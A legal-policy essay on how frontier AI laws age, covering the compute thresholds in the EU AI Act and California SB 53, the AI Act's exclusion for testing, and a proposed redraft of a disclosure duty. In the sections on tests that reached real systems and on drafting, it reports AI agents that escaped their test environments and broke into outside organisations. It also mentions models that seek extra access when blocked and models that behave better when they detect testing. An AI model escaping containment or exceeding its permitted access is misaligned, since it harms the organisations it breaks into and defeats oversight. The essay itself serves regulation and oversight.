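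### When a court refuses to update a word

The Atomic Energy Act and the recital on identifiability both direct officials and judges to consider current technology. Most statutes do not, so judges have to decide whether an old word covers a new invention. British courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", meaning they interpret it in light of changes since its enactment, including technological changes that nobody could have foreseen. For example, a 1990 Act defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, but the House of Lords, then the highest British court, later applied the Act to embryos created by a new method without fertilisation.

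The UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd* (2023) shows the limits of the principle. Newspapers had been free of value added tax (VAT) since the UK introduced the tax in 1973, and News Corp argued that this relief covered the digital editions of The Times, The Sun and their Sunday titles between 2010 and 2016. All five judges ruled against the company, even though the digital editions had essentially the same content as the print ones and served the relief's purpose, promoting literacy and informed public debate, equally well.

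Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows, who wrote for the majority, accepted the principle but applied it narrowly. EU law required courts to interpret VAT exemptions strictly and barred the UK from extending its zero rates beyond those of 31 December 1975. On that date a newspaper was a printed object that people could read without a separate device. Colour photographs or a substitute for paper would not have changed this, but the judges considered a digital edition different in kind. They also thought that relying on the purpose of the relief would extend it too far, since an online rolling news service also informs the public and nobody calls it a newspaper.

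Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but doubted that the "always speaking" principle was useful. He distinguished the meaning of a word, which stays fixed, from the things it applies to, which can change. Words such as "safe" or "reasonable" call for today's values, because Parliament can expect values to change, and courts should also use today's scientific knowledge. But he regarded new technology as "an essentially neutral factor", and thought judges should ask whether the new thing fits the word, given the purpose of the law. Victorian judges did this when they held that bicycles were "carriages" under a law against furious driving but not under a law that set road tolls.

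Lord Leggatt's approach is close to the test for drift, under which a change in application needs no special doctrine because the legal test stays the same. It also suggests why a legislature might refer expressly to current technology, since doing so makes technological change matter where it would otherwise make no difference. The bicycle cases indicate that courts tend to read laws that protect the public more broadly than tax laws, which helps explain why "personal data" has expanded more easily than "newspapers".

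If a court refuses to extend a word's meaning to a new technology, the legislature has to amend the statute. A 2018 EU directive allowed member states to give digital newspapers the same VAT treatment as printed ones, and the UK did so from 1 May 2020. By then, News Corp's digital editions had been subject to the tax for almost ten years.

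## How the scope of frontier AI laws ages

Laws on frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, have to define which models are advanced enough to regulate. The EU, California and New York all count the computation a developer used in training. The EU also compares a model with the best ones of the day and ties legal duties to the model's release. Legislators chose these tests when more training computation was the main way to improve models and a model could do little harm before its release. Both are less true now.

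### The models and developers that the laws cover

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

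The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The European Commission notes that the duties start only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

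California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets a higher compute threshold and has no test of capability. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by its developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's definitions.

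| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Other ways to qualify | Matching the most advanced models, or a Commission decision | None | None |
| Revenue condition | None | $500 million a year for the main duties | $500 million a year for the main duties |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

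The revenue condition spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet can train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and still be subject only to the lighter duties.

### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it, and nobody has to agree on a test for dangerous abilities. But legislators care about what a model can do, and the threshold is a good proxy for that only while a given amount of computation produces about the same capability.

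Suppose training methods become *k* times more efficient each year, so that a developer needs only 1/*k* as much computation to reach the same capability. After *t* years, a model trained exactly at the threshold matches one that once needed *k*ᵗ times as much. With *k* = 3 and two years, this is

3² = 9.

A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would then be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Matching a 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would require only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026.

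A hypothetical company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, five times the EU threshold. Two years later, a competitor builds an equally capable model with a ninth of the computation, about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The presumption applies only to the first model. This is a shift of application, because neither the threshold nor the way of counting computation has changed.

By the same arithmetic, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals about 2.1 years of efficiency gains at *k* = 3. A model just above the EU's threshold today would therefore be as capable as one that was just above California's two years ago, but SB 53 would not cover it.

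An annual factor of three is close to the best-known historical estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the computation needed by a factor of 8 over two years. The plausible range gives a two-year reduction of between about 3 and 28 times, so even the historical rate leaves a lot of doubt about how fast a threshold ages.

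The rate may have changed since then. If *k* were now 10, a threshold would lose a factor of 100 in two years.

The formula also assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which may not be true. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers can afford 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption starts to cover models that are nowhere near the best. The fixed threshold therefore covers too many models relative to the frontier, even though it misses too many that reach a given level of danger. A provider in the EU can contest the presumption, but a developer in California cannot argue that a model above 10²⁶ operations is harmless.

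### Distillation and computation after training

Distillation gives a model capability without the training compute it would otherwise need. A developer uses a large model (the teacher) to write examples, then trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word), while writing a token takes about two per parameter.

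Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on them:

writing the examples: 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³

training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³

Together that is 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6% of the EU threshold. If the student had already used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its earlier training, the total would still be only 5.6 × 10²⁴. A recital of the AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards the total, so the computation the teacher used to generate text probably counts. Training the teacher took much more computation, but the recital does not clearly count that towards the student's total.

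The student will not match the teacher at everything, but it may come close on the tasks in the examples. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines still treat a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger original was one. The basic duties, such as technical documentation, therefore still apply, but this doesn't settle whether the variant also poses a systemic risk. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended act follows California's definitions, which have no such clause.

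Developers also get more out of a model by letting it work longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster around the time that more developers began to spend more computation on running models, make heavier use of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the success of its own attempts), and have models write out their reasoning. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on coding tests that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

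Reinforcement learning is part of training, so it counts towards the thresholds. A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that for some leading models it had almost reached the scale of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Computation spent on running a finished model does not count, however large its effect. If a thousand copies of a model with 100 billion parameters each write a million tokens while working on the same problem, they may solve it where a single copy would not, yet together they use 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a fifty-thousandth of the EU threshold.

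In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for instance because of their reach or "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. The Commission can designate such a model only after identifying it.

### Matching "the most advanced" models

Gains in efficiency cannot make the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities outdated. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model that equals the leading ones with a tenth of their computation still meets the definition, because the standard is whatever the most advanced models can do at the time.

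A relative test is weak because a model can fall outside it without changing. Suppose one of the best models of 2026 can find and exploit security flaws in hospital software. By 2028 other models are far better, so it no longer matches the most advanced ones. It can still do everything it could do before, and if its developer published the weights, thousands of people may have copies. Yet the same danger may no longer be a "systemic risk" in the legal sense, since that term covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

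Germany's Atomic Energy Act also referred to the current state of knowledge, but new knowledge could only add to an operator's duties. Under the AI Act, progress by other developers can end a provider's duties.

The European Commission treats this as intended. It reads the definition as covering the most advanced models "at that point in time", and says the list may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation". This makes sense for some risks, since hospitals can repair their software, perhaps with the help of a newer model, and a regulator with limited staff should look at the newest models first. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because a model that gives useful help with one in 2026 will give the same help in 2028, whatever else is on the market.

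The fixed compute threshold reduces the problem for large models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP remains subject to the presumption after others overtake it, and its provider has to make the case for releasing it from the strict duties. The presumption doesn't cover an efficient model trained with less computation. Such a model came under the strict duties only because it matched the most advanced models, and it can leave them when it no longer does, unless the Commission designates it.

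It is also unclear which models set the standard. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release, so a laboratory's best unreleased model probably does not count. This keeps the comparison public, but the models that the law treats as "the most advanced" may be less advanced than unreleased ones. Even for a released model, the first assessment may be too low. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, the legislators warn that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after it reaches the market.

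### Before a model reaches the market

The AI Act is product law, and much of it depends on when a product reaches customers. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. An AI system can also be "put into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. The scope provision on general-purpose models does not mention putting into service. Article 2(8), quoted by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* gives the ordinary reading, which is that the Act regulates a model only if it is placed on the EU market.

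Regulating a product only once it reaches customers works well for toasters. A prototype that catches fire in the factory can't harm customers, and workplace safety law covers the risk to workers. A legislature could reasonably expect an AI model in a laboratory not to harm customers before release either, as long as the model could act only on what its testers gave it.

The exclusion produces odd results even without an accident. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish a model alongside a paper, on a platform such as GitHub, may come under the Act. On the ordinary reading, the Act does not cover a company that keeps a far more capable model to itself.

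### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI models that companies were testing got into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

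OpenAI and Anthropic gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Constantin reports that the office's first requests to leading providers asked, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

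Whether it may do so here is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides from that report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

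An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, "the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but the official's test is hard to find in the Act's text. No provision brings a model under the Act because it has had an effect in the EU. The definition of systemic risk mentions a significant impact on the EU market, but it describes the risks a provider must deal with, not when the provider's duties begin.

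The Commission gave Soares a better argument, which is that the duties run from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. Article 52 also supports it, because a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A company can learn this before training ends, so the duty would make little sense if nothing applied until release. In this view, a break-in during a test is evidence that the company failed to assess a risk it was already required to assess. Stanciuc's account of the planned investigations also supports this view.

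A lawyer on Scannell's side could accept all this for models that eventually reach the market. Once a company releases a model, the Commission can review how the company handled the risks during development. If the company never releases the model, there may be no regulated model on which to base that review. A company could then avoid the review by scrapping whichever model escaped. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers could similarly get around the power to restrict or recall a model by saying they have shut it down and now use a different one.

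Some of these cases may depend on when the test took place, because the exclusion covers testing before release and not tests of a model the company already sells. If the model under test is a new version of one on the market, someone has to decide whether it is still the same model. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report about an earlier incident, in May, when models under test interacted with a public software repository. If OpenAI had not yet released those models, the Commission must already think that at least one duty applies during testing.

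The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, "with a view to gathering reliable and robust data". An agent inside another company's servers is certainly in real-world conditions, but a company that believed it was running a simulation did not have that aim. The definition fits a planned trial, such as one of a self-driving bus, much better than an accident.

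The two sides describe different kinds of change under the test for drift. A typical model of 2023 could not have left its test environment and broken into a company, so excluding tests posed little risk to the public. If Scannell is right, the exclusion's meaning has not changed, but it now covers break-ins too, and the Act has lost part of its function. If the Commission enforces the Act on the official's theory, it reinterprets the exclusion, because whether the exclusion applies would depend on a model's effects instead of its release. The lifecycle argument requires less reinterpretation, since it relies on duties that have been in the text from the beginning.

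Other laws still apply to the companies whichever side wins. Article 2(8) itself requires testers to comply with the rest of EU law, including data protection law. But those laws mostly deal with harm after a break-in. They do not require a company to assess beforehand whether its model might escape.

### Models at work inside a laboratory

Laboratories also use models for real work before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and companies now use unreleased models to write code and help develop their successors. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act covers this internal use. If it does, the Commission could apply the Act to some unreleased models without treating a model's escape as a release.

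Pistillo's main argument is that a model falls under the Act once the company that built it gives it to its own staff as part of an AI system, even if no customer has ever used it. To be useful to staff, a model needs tools and access to the company's files, which make it part of an AI system. The company puts that system into service when it gives it to its staff. Under Recital 97, a model that its provider has built into its own system counts as placed on the market once the provider puts that system into service.

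The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. That reading would bring the models that matter most here within the law's scope even when they are used only for such processes.

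The argument has weak points. It depends on a recital, which is not binding. "Own use" also has to take place in the EU, while the largest American laboratories do most of their work in the United States. Pistillo answers that the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output, as when an American laboratory shares the results with its European staff. The line between a model and a system is also uncertain. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either. They propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus other components such as an interface. By that definition, an agent with tools is a system.

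A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems built specifically for scientific research and development and used for nothing else. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a general-purpose model that the company also plans to sell has more than one purpose, and the Act treats research aimed at products separately from scientific research.

Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific and product research from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, while work on scaling up production is product research. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, but using a model to speed up the training of the next product would not. An experiment that ends inside another company's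 systems would be hard to count as controlled.

The analogy is open to challenge. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and scientific research under the GDPR includes privately funded work and technological development. A court that adopted this broad meaning would leave much more of a laboratory's work outside the AI Act.

California's SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because its duties don't depend on whether an escaped model has reached a market. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" (quoted in Pistillo) of their frontier models, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training one. But the law still defines frontier models by a training compute threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not qualify, even if it were the most capable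 model in the world and had just broken out of a test.

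## Drafting frontier AI duties that keep their function

A legislature that wants to cover the most capable models before their release, however much computation their training used, has to decide how general the law's wording should be, who may later specify what it requires, and what happens if nobody does. Lawyers disagree about which of these decisions matters most.

### Four views of law and new technology

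Supporters of neutral standards say a law should state the result it requires and leave the means open, because nobody can predict how the technology will develop. The European Commission took this view when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the German court in the Kalkar case had said much the same about nuclear law.

The history of the AI Act only partly supports technology-neutral drafting. The 2021 proposal sorted AI by its uses, such as credit scoring, and did not consider models with no particular use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy had objected that stricter duties for some of these models would break with technology neutrality. But the neutral draft was already too narrow before it passed, and the new chapter widened it by addressing one kind of technology.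 Without that chapter, the Act would have had no special duties for the most capable models.

Someone also has to specify what neutral requirements mean in practice. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to produce technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026.

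Supporters of specific rules reply that a company can comply only if it can tell in advance what the law requires. The EU accepted this argument in 2026 for the term "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. In the amending regulation, the legislators explain that the old definition was not clear enough for providers to classify their own systems and risked covering too many of them. The American legal scholar Paul Ohm argues that naming a technology in a law is also more democratic, because elected representatives have to debate the law again when the technology changes, whereas a broad standard lets agencies and courts decide. But a legislature may not revisit the law for many years, and a fixed rule can lose much of its effect in the meantime.

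Bennett Moses thinks both sides expect too much of wording. In her example of car brakes, a rule that requires a short stopping distance treats all existing brakes fairly, but it would penalise a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The legislature could avoid this by enacting the rule's ultimate goal, that "all must act so as to preserve human life", but no manufacturer would build a safer car because of that. She advises legislatures to use the most general goal at which a law still works in practice. Expert agencies should then supply the details, judges should interpret laws by their purpose, and law reform bodies should look for rules that no longer fit.

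She wrote in 2007, when US courts still deferred to agencies under *Chevron*, and she relied on that deference to settle uncertainty quickly. *Loper Bright* has since ended that deference. In the EU, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded safety information from leading AI developers within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers in August 2026. That supports her view, because the Commission acted even though lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers testing at all. But an agency needs enough staff to use its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

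In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that legislatures should mostly hold back. He describes a pattern that began with the printing press, in which people admire a new technology, then fear it and then legislate. In his view, the resulting laws rest on guesses about where the technology is going and favour large companies, which have the most influence over the drafting. He wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general", and thinks existing law on negligence, defective products and fraud can handle most harm from AI.

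His best example concerns opacity. An old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court presume carelessness when an accident ordinarily happens only if someone was careless. In the leading case, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a pedestrian. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves, a US court let the claims proceed although the claimant's expert could not identify the precise software error. The German presumption that a bank relied on a credit score similarly helps a person who cannot see inside the system.

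But these doctrines apply only after someone has been injured and knows whom to sue. They give developers a reason to be careful but give authorities no advance warning, and no court can compensate the victims of a large enough disaster. Dickinson also accepts that it may be impossible to assign fault for the behaviour of some AI systems.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* shares his doubts about prediction. It argues that the EU still drafts rules as if technology advanced in a straight line, even though AI develops unpredictably.

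In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues propose that a legislature begin with broad principles and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. They consider nine safety practices separately, including model evaluations and the security of model weights, and ask how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it. The answers can differ between practices, so a legislature might set rules for storing weights long before it could set rules for explaining models.

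Moving from principles to detailed rules assumes that knowledge accumulates, but the knowledge needed to explain decisions has partly declined. A lender in 1980 understood its scorecard better than a bank today understands its language model. A legislature that had written detailed rules for explaining scorecards would have had to return to principles.

### A clause to redraft

Suppose a legislature starts with this duty:

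> Developers shall give the authority meaningful information about how the model makes safety-relevant decisions.

This clause repeats the "logic involved" duty, except that the explanation goes to an authority instead of the customer. A developer could answer with a general description of how it trained the model and a sample of the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The illustrative redraft below, which no legislature has proposed, changes the clause in steps.

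The word "meaningful" leaves open what the information is for. The GDPR has the same gap, and almost seven years passed before the CJEU held that people need the information mainly to contest decisions. A legislature might as well state the purpose of a vague duty, because courts and regulators use purpose to interpret such duties anyway. For frontier AI, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the code's measures by its wording, context and purpose, and turns it into a detailed checklist. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and the measure requires companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk.

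A purpose can also narrow a duty. Once the CJEU had named contesting as the main purpose, it became easier to argue that someone whom no bank has refused needs no explanation. And a purpose cannot stretch every word, as News Corp learned when it lost its tax case even though digital newspapers served the aim of the relief as well as printed ones did. The first paragraph therefore states a fairly broad purpose and drops the phrase "makes decisions", which assumes a process that someone can describe:

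> 1. Developers shall give the authority the information it needs to foresee when a model could cause serious harm and to have the developer prevent that harm.

**A test of what the recipient can do.** A duty that depends on what the reader can do would have caught the lender whose letter stayed the same but became useless once a machine-learned model replaced the scorecard:

> 2. The information is sufficient only if it enables a qualified evaluator to predict, in situations that the authority chooses, when the model will attempt a seriously harmful act.

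The authority has to score these predictions carefully. Suppose it writes 200 situations, and the model tries to get around a security control in 20 of them. An evaluator who knows nothing about the model and always predicts "no attempt" is right 180 times, or 90%. A second evaluator has the developer's information. She predicts an attempt in 30 situations and is right about 16 of them. She also correctly predicts no attempt in 166 others, so her overall accuracy is

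(16 + 166) / 200 = 91%.

The information let her foresee 16 of the 20 attempts instead of none, yet it looks almost worthless by this measure. The authority should count missed attempts and false alarms separately.

An authority with few experts may choose easy situations for the test, and a developer would then pass with poor information. Even so, the test requires someone to use the information, whereas a developer of clinical software in the US can qualify for the exemption with a summary that no doctor reads.

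**A check against behaviour.** CK, the customer in the Austrian case, could not tell whether the explanation she received was true. A frontier AI authority has a similar problem. In an open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties on AI companies rest on the companies' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance those about computation and test results.

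Good predictions do not prove that an explanation is true. Suppose a developer says its model leaves real companies alone because it recognises them. In fact, the model stops only when a website displays a legal notice, and every real company in the test had one. The evaluator would predict the model's behaviour correctly until it met a company without a notice. To find the error, someone has to change one fact at a time, as the bank did when it reran its agent with and without the missed payment:

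> 3. The developer shall test each claim in the information by changing the relevant facts and observing the model. The developer shall report every mismatch and let the authority repeat the tests on the same version.

Tests of this kind can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, the chance that 1,000 test runs show nothing is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

A company that runs the model a million times should still expect about 100 such events. A model might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

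**A stated consequence.** When the CFPB barred lenders from using models they could not explain, it did so only in guidance, which it withdrew three years later. A later agency head could not withdraw a consequence that is in the statute itself. The AI Act lets the Commission fine providers and restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains. The Commission has to decide to use these powers, whereas the next paragraph takes effect without a decision:

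> 4. A developer that cannot provide sufficient information shall tell the authority. Until it can provide that information, it may run the model only in isolation from other people's systems, or on conditions that the authority sets.

A complete ban would be simpler, but because it is a stricter consequence, companies would gain more by complying only on paper, for example by having an employee approve whatever the system decides. The "conditions" in paragraph 4 follow US medical law, which puts unexplained software under stricter rules instead of banning it. They are the paragraph's weakest point, because an authority under political pressure could set conditions that hardly restrict anything.

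### Examples and a minimum

Much of the concrete detail in the older duties comes from worked examples. US lenders know from the official commentary that "length of residence" is an acceptable reason for a refusal. Examples can also mislead. The European regulators' example of a refused loan mentioned past arrears but no scoring points, so a lender could copy it and leave the applicant unable to work out what would change the result. In 2020 the CFPB used a comment about the age of a car to reassure lenders with AI models, and in 2022 it used the same comment to warn them.

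An annex can reduce this risk by including bad answers. An insufficient one might say: "We trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and it refused 99% of them in our tests." This gives no hint of when the other 1% occurs. A better answer might say: "When the model cannot finish a task with the access it has, it looks for other access in about one run in twelve. It does so less often if its instructions name a person to ask. We have not tested tasks longer than eight hours." Developers will still be tempted to copy the good answer and change the numbers, so the clause has to say that copying is not enough:

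> 5. The annex gives examples of sufficient and insufficient information. A developer that follows an example must still meet paragraph 2.

Writing a minimum duty into the statute prevents an agency from lowering it through guidance. In 2026 the FDA reduced what it expects developers of clinical software to disclose, although the statute had not changed. The CFPB's withdrawal of its circulars weakened the content of the duty less, because the words "specific reasons" are in the statute. The French decree on public algorithms goes further and lists what an authority must disclose, including the parameters and their weights.

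That French list also shows how a minimum can age. It suits a benefits office with a scorecard, but an office that applied it to a large model could end up disclosing billions of numbers. A minimum should last longer if it consists of records of what happened, because these remain useful whatever is inside the model:

> 6. No guidance may excuse a developer from giving the authority (a) all results of the tests in paragraph 3, including failures, (b) a list of the tools and access the model had, and (c) a report of every time the model went beyond that access.

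Some developers will provide these records and nothing else. Paragraph 2 should prevent that, but only if the authority actually runs its prediction test.

### Powers and deadlines for updating

The EU and California both provide for updates to their definitions of frontier models. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which amends parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms or hardware become more efficient.

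The AI Act sets no date for updating its compute threshold for models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. In February 2026 the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The July 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and by early December nobody had reported a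 delegated act changing it.

California's SB 53 sets a deadline for reviewing its definitions but provides a weaker power to change them. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which the legislature can adopt or ignore. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither mechanism had changed a definition.

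Updating a law can make it less strict. France and Germany wanted to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. That would release some ordinary models from the strict duties, but it would also put more of the efficient models below the threshold. An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation, and that the EU should add measures of capability when it adjusts the threshold.

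A legislature can set a deadline for action. The amended AI Act, for example, gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt certain other delegated acts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But a deadline alone achieves little, and the standards bodies missed two, so there should also be a consequence for missing it. The review also needs a useful question, such as one from Bennett Moses's checklist for law reform bodies: does a rule achieve its goal only because some things do not exist yet? If the drafters had asked this about the AI Act's exclusion of testing, they might have noticed that it was safe only as long as models could not leave a test environment.

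> 7. By 1 March each year the authority shall revise the annex and publish its finding on whether any part of this section works only because models cannot yet do something. If the authority is more than six months late, the annex lapses and the rest of the section continues to apply.

When the annex lapses, developers lose their examples, which gives them a reason to press for the review. The duty does not get weaker, so an authority cannot relax it by doing nothing. But the authority's delay leaves developers with less certainty, and they may fairly complain about that.

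### Three changes in the technology

The first change is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Under the original clause, a developer could hand over its model's written reasoning as the required information. If the next model wrote one line and then acted, the developer could hand over that line and say it had nothing else.

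The redraft does not depend on written reasoning, so it continues to apply. A developer would have to help evaluators predict the model's behaviour by other means, such as the tests in paragraph 3. If those were not good enough, the model would come under the limits in paragraph 4. This would give developers a reason to keep a model's reasoning readable, because they could use a less readable model in fewer ways. But developers may be unable to meet paragraph 2 for any frontier model. In that case, the authority's conditions would set developers' obligations in practice, and the rest of the clause would only determine who has to ask for those conditions.

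Harm during testing exposes a gap, because the seven paragraphs do not say when the duty starts. If a legislature inserted them into the AI Act, a developer could argue that the exclusion for testing still applied. The duty cannot simply require full information from the first day either, since a developer learns how a model behaves by testing it. Paragraph 4 allows for this by permitting tests in isolation. But a company may sincerely believe that its test environment is closed when it is not, so the clause should depend on the actual connection:

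> 8. This section applies from a model's first test, whether or not the developer releases the model. A model runs in isolation only if it has no working route to other people's systems, whatever the developer believed.

This would not have stopped an agent from breaking into another company in the summer of 2026, but it would have put the developer in breach without a dispute over when a model reaches the market. The authority would also have learned of the break-in sooner. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for all instances in which their models breached containment. Under paragraph 6, both companies would have to report such breaches without being asked.

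The redraft also has to say which models it covers. If it borrowed a compute threshold, small models with frontier abilities would escape it, and a comparison with the best models would release a dangerous one as soon as others overtook it. A fixed list of abilities avoids both problems:

> 9. This section applies to every model that, with the tools its developer provides, has any of the dangerous abilities listed in the second annex, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

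The redraft refers to tools because a model may be able to do much more inside a larger system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court blamed the developers of an app called AlienChat, not the underlying model, because other parts of the app had drawn out the obscene content. Similarly, a company that adds powerful tools to someone else's harmless model may create an ability that the model's developer never tested. The redraft would not cover that ability unless it also treated the company as a developer.

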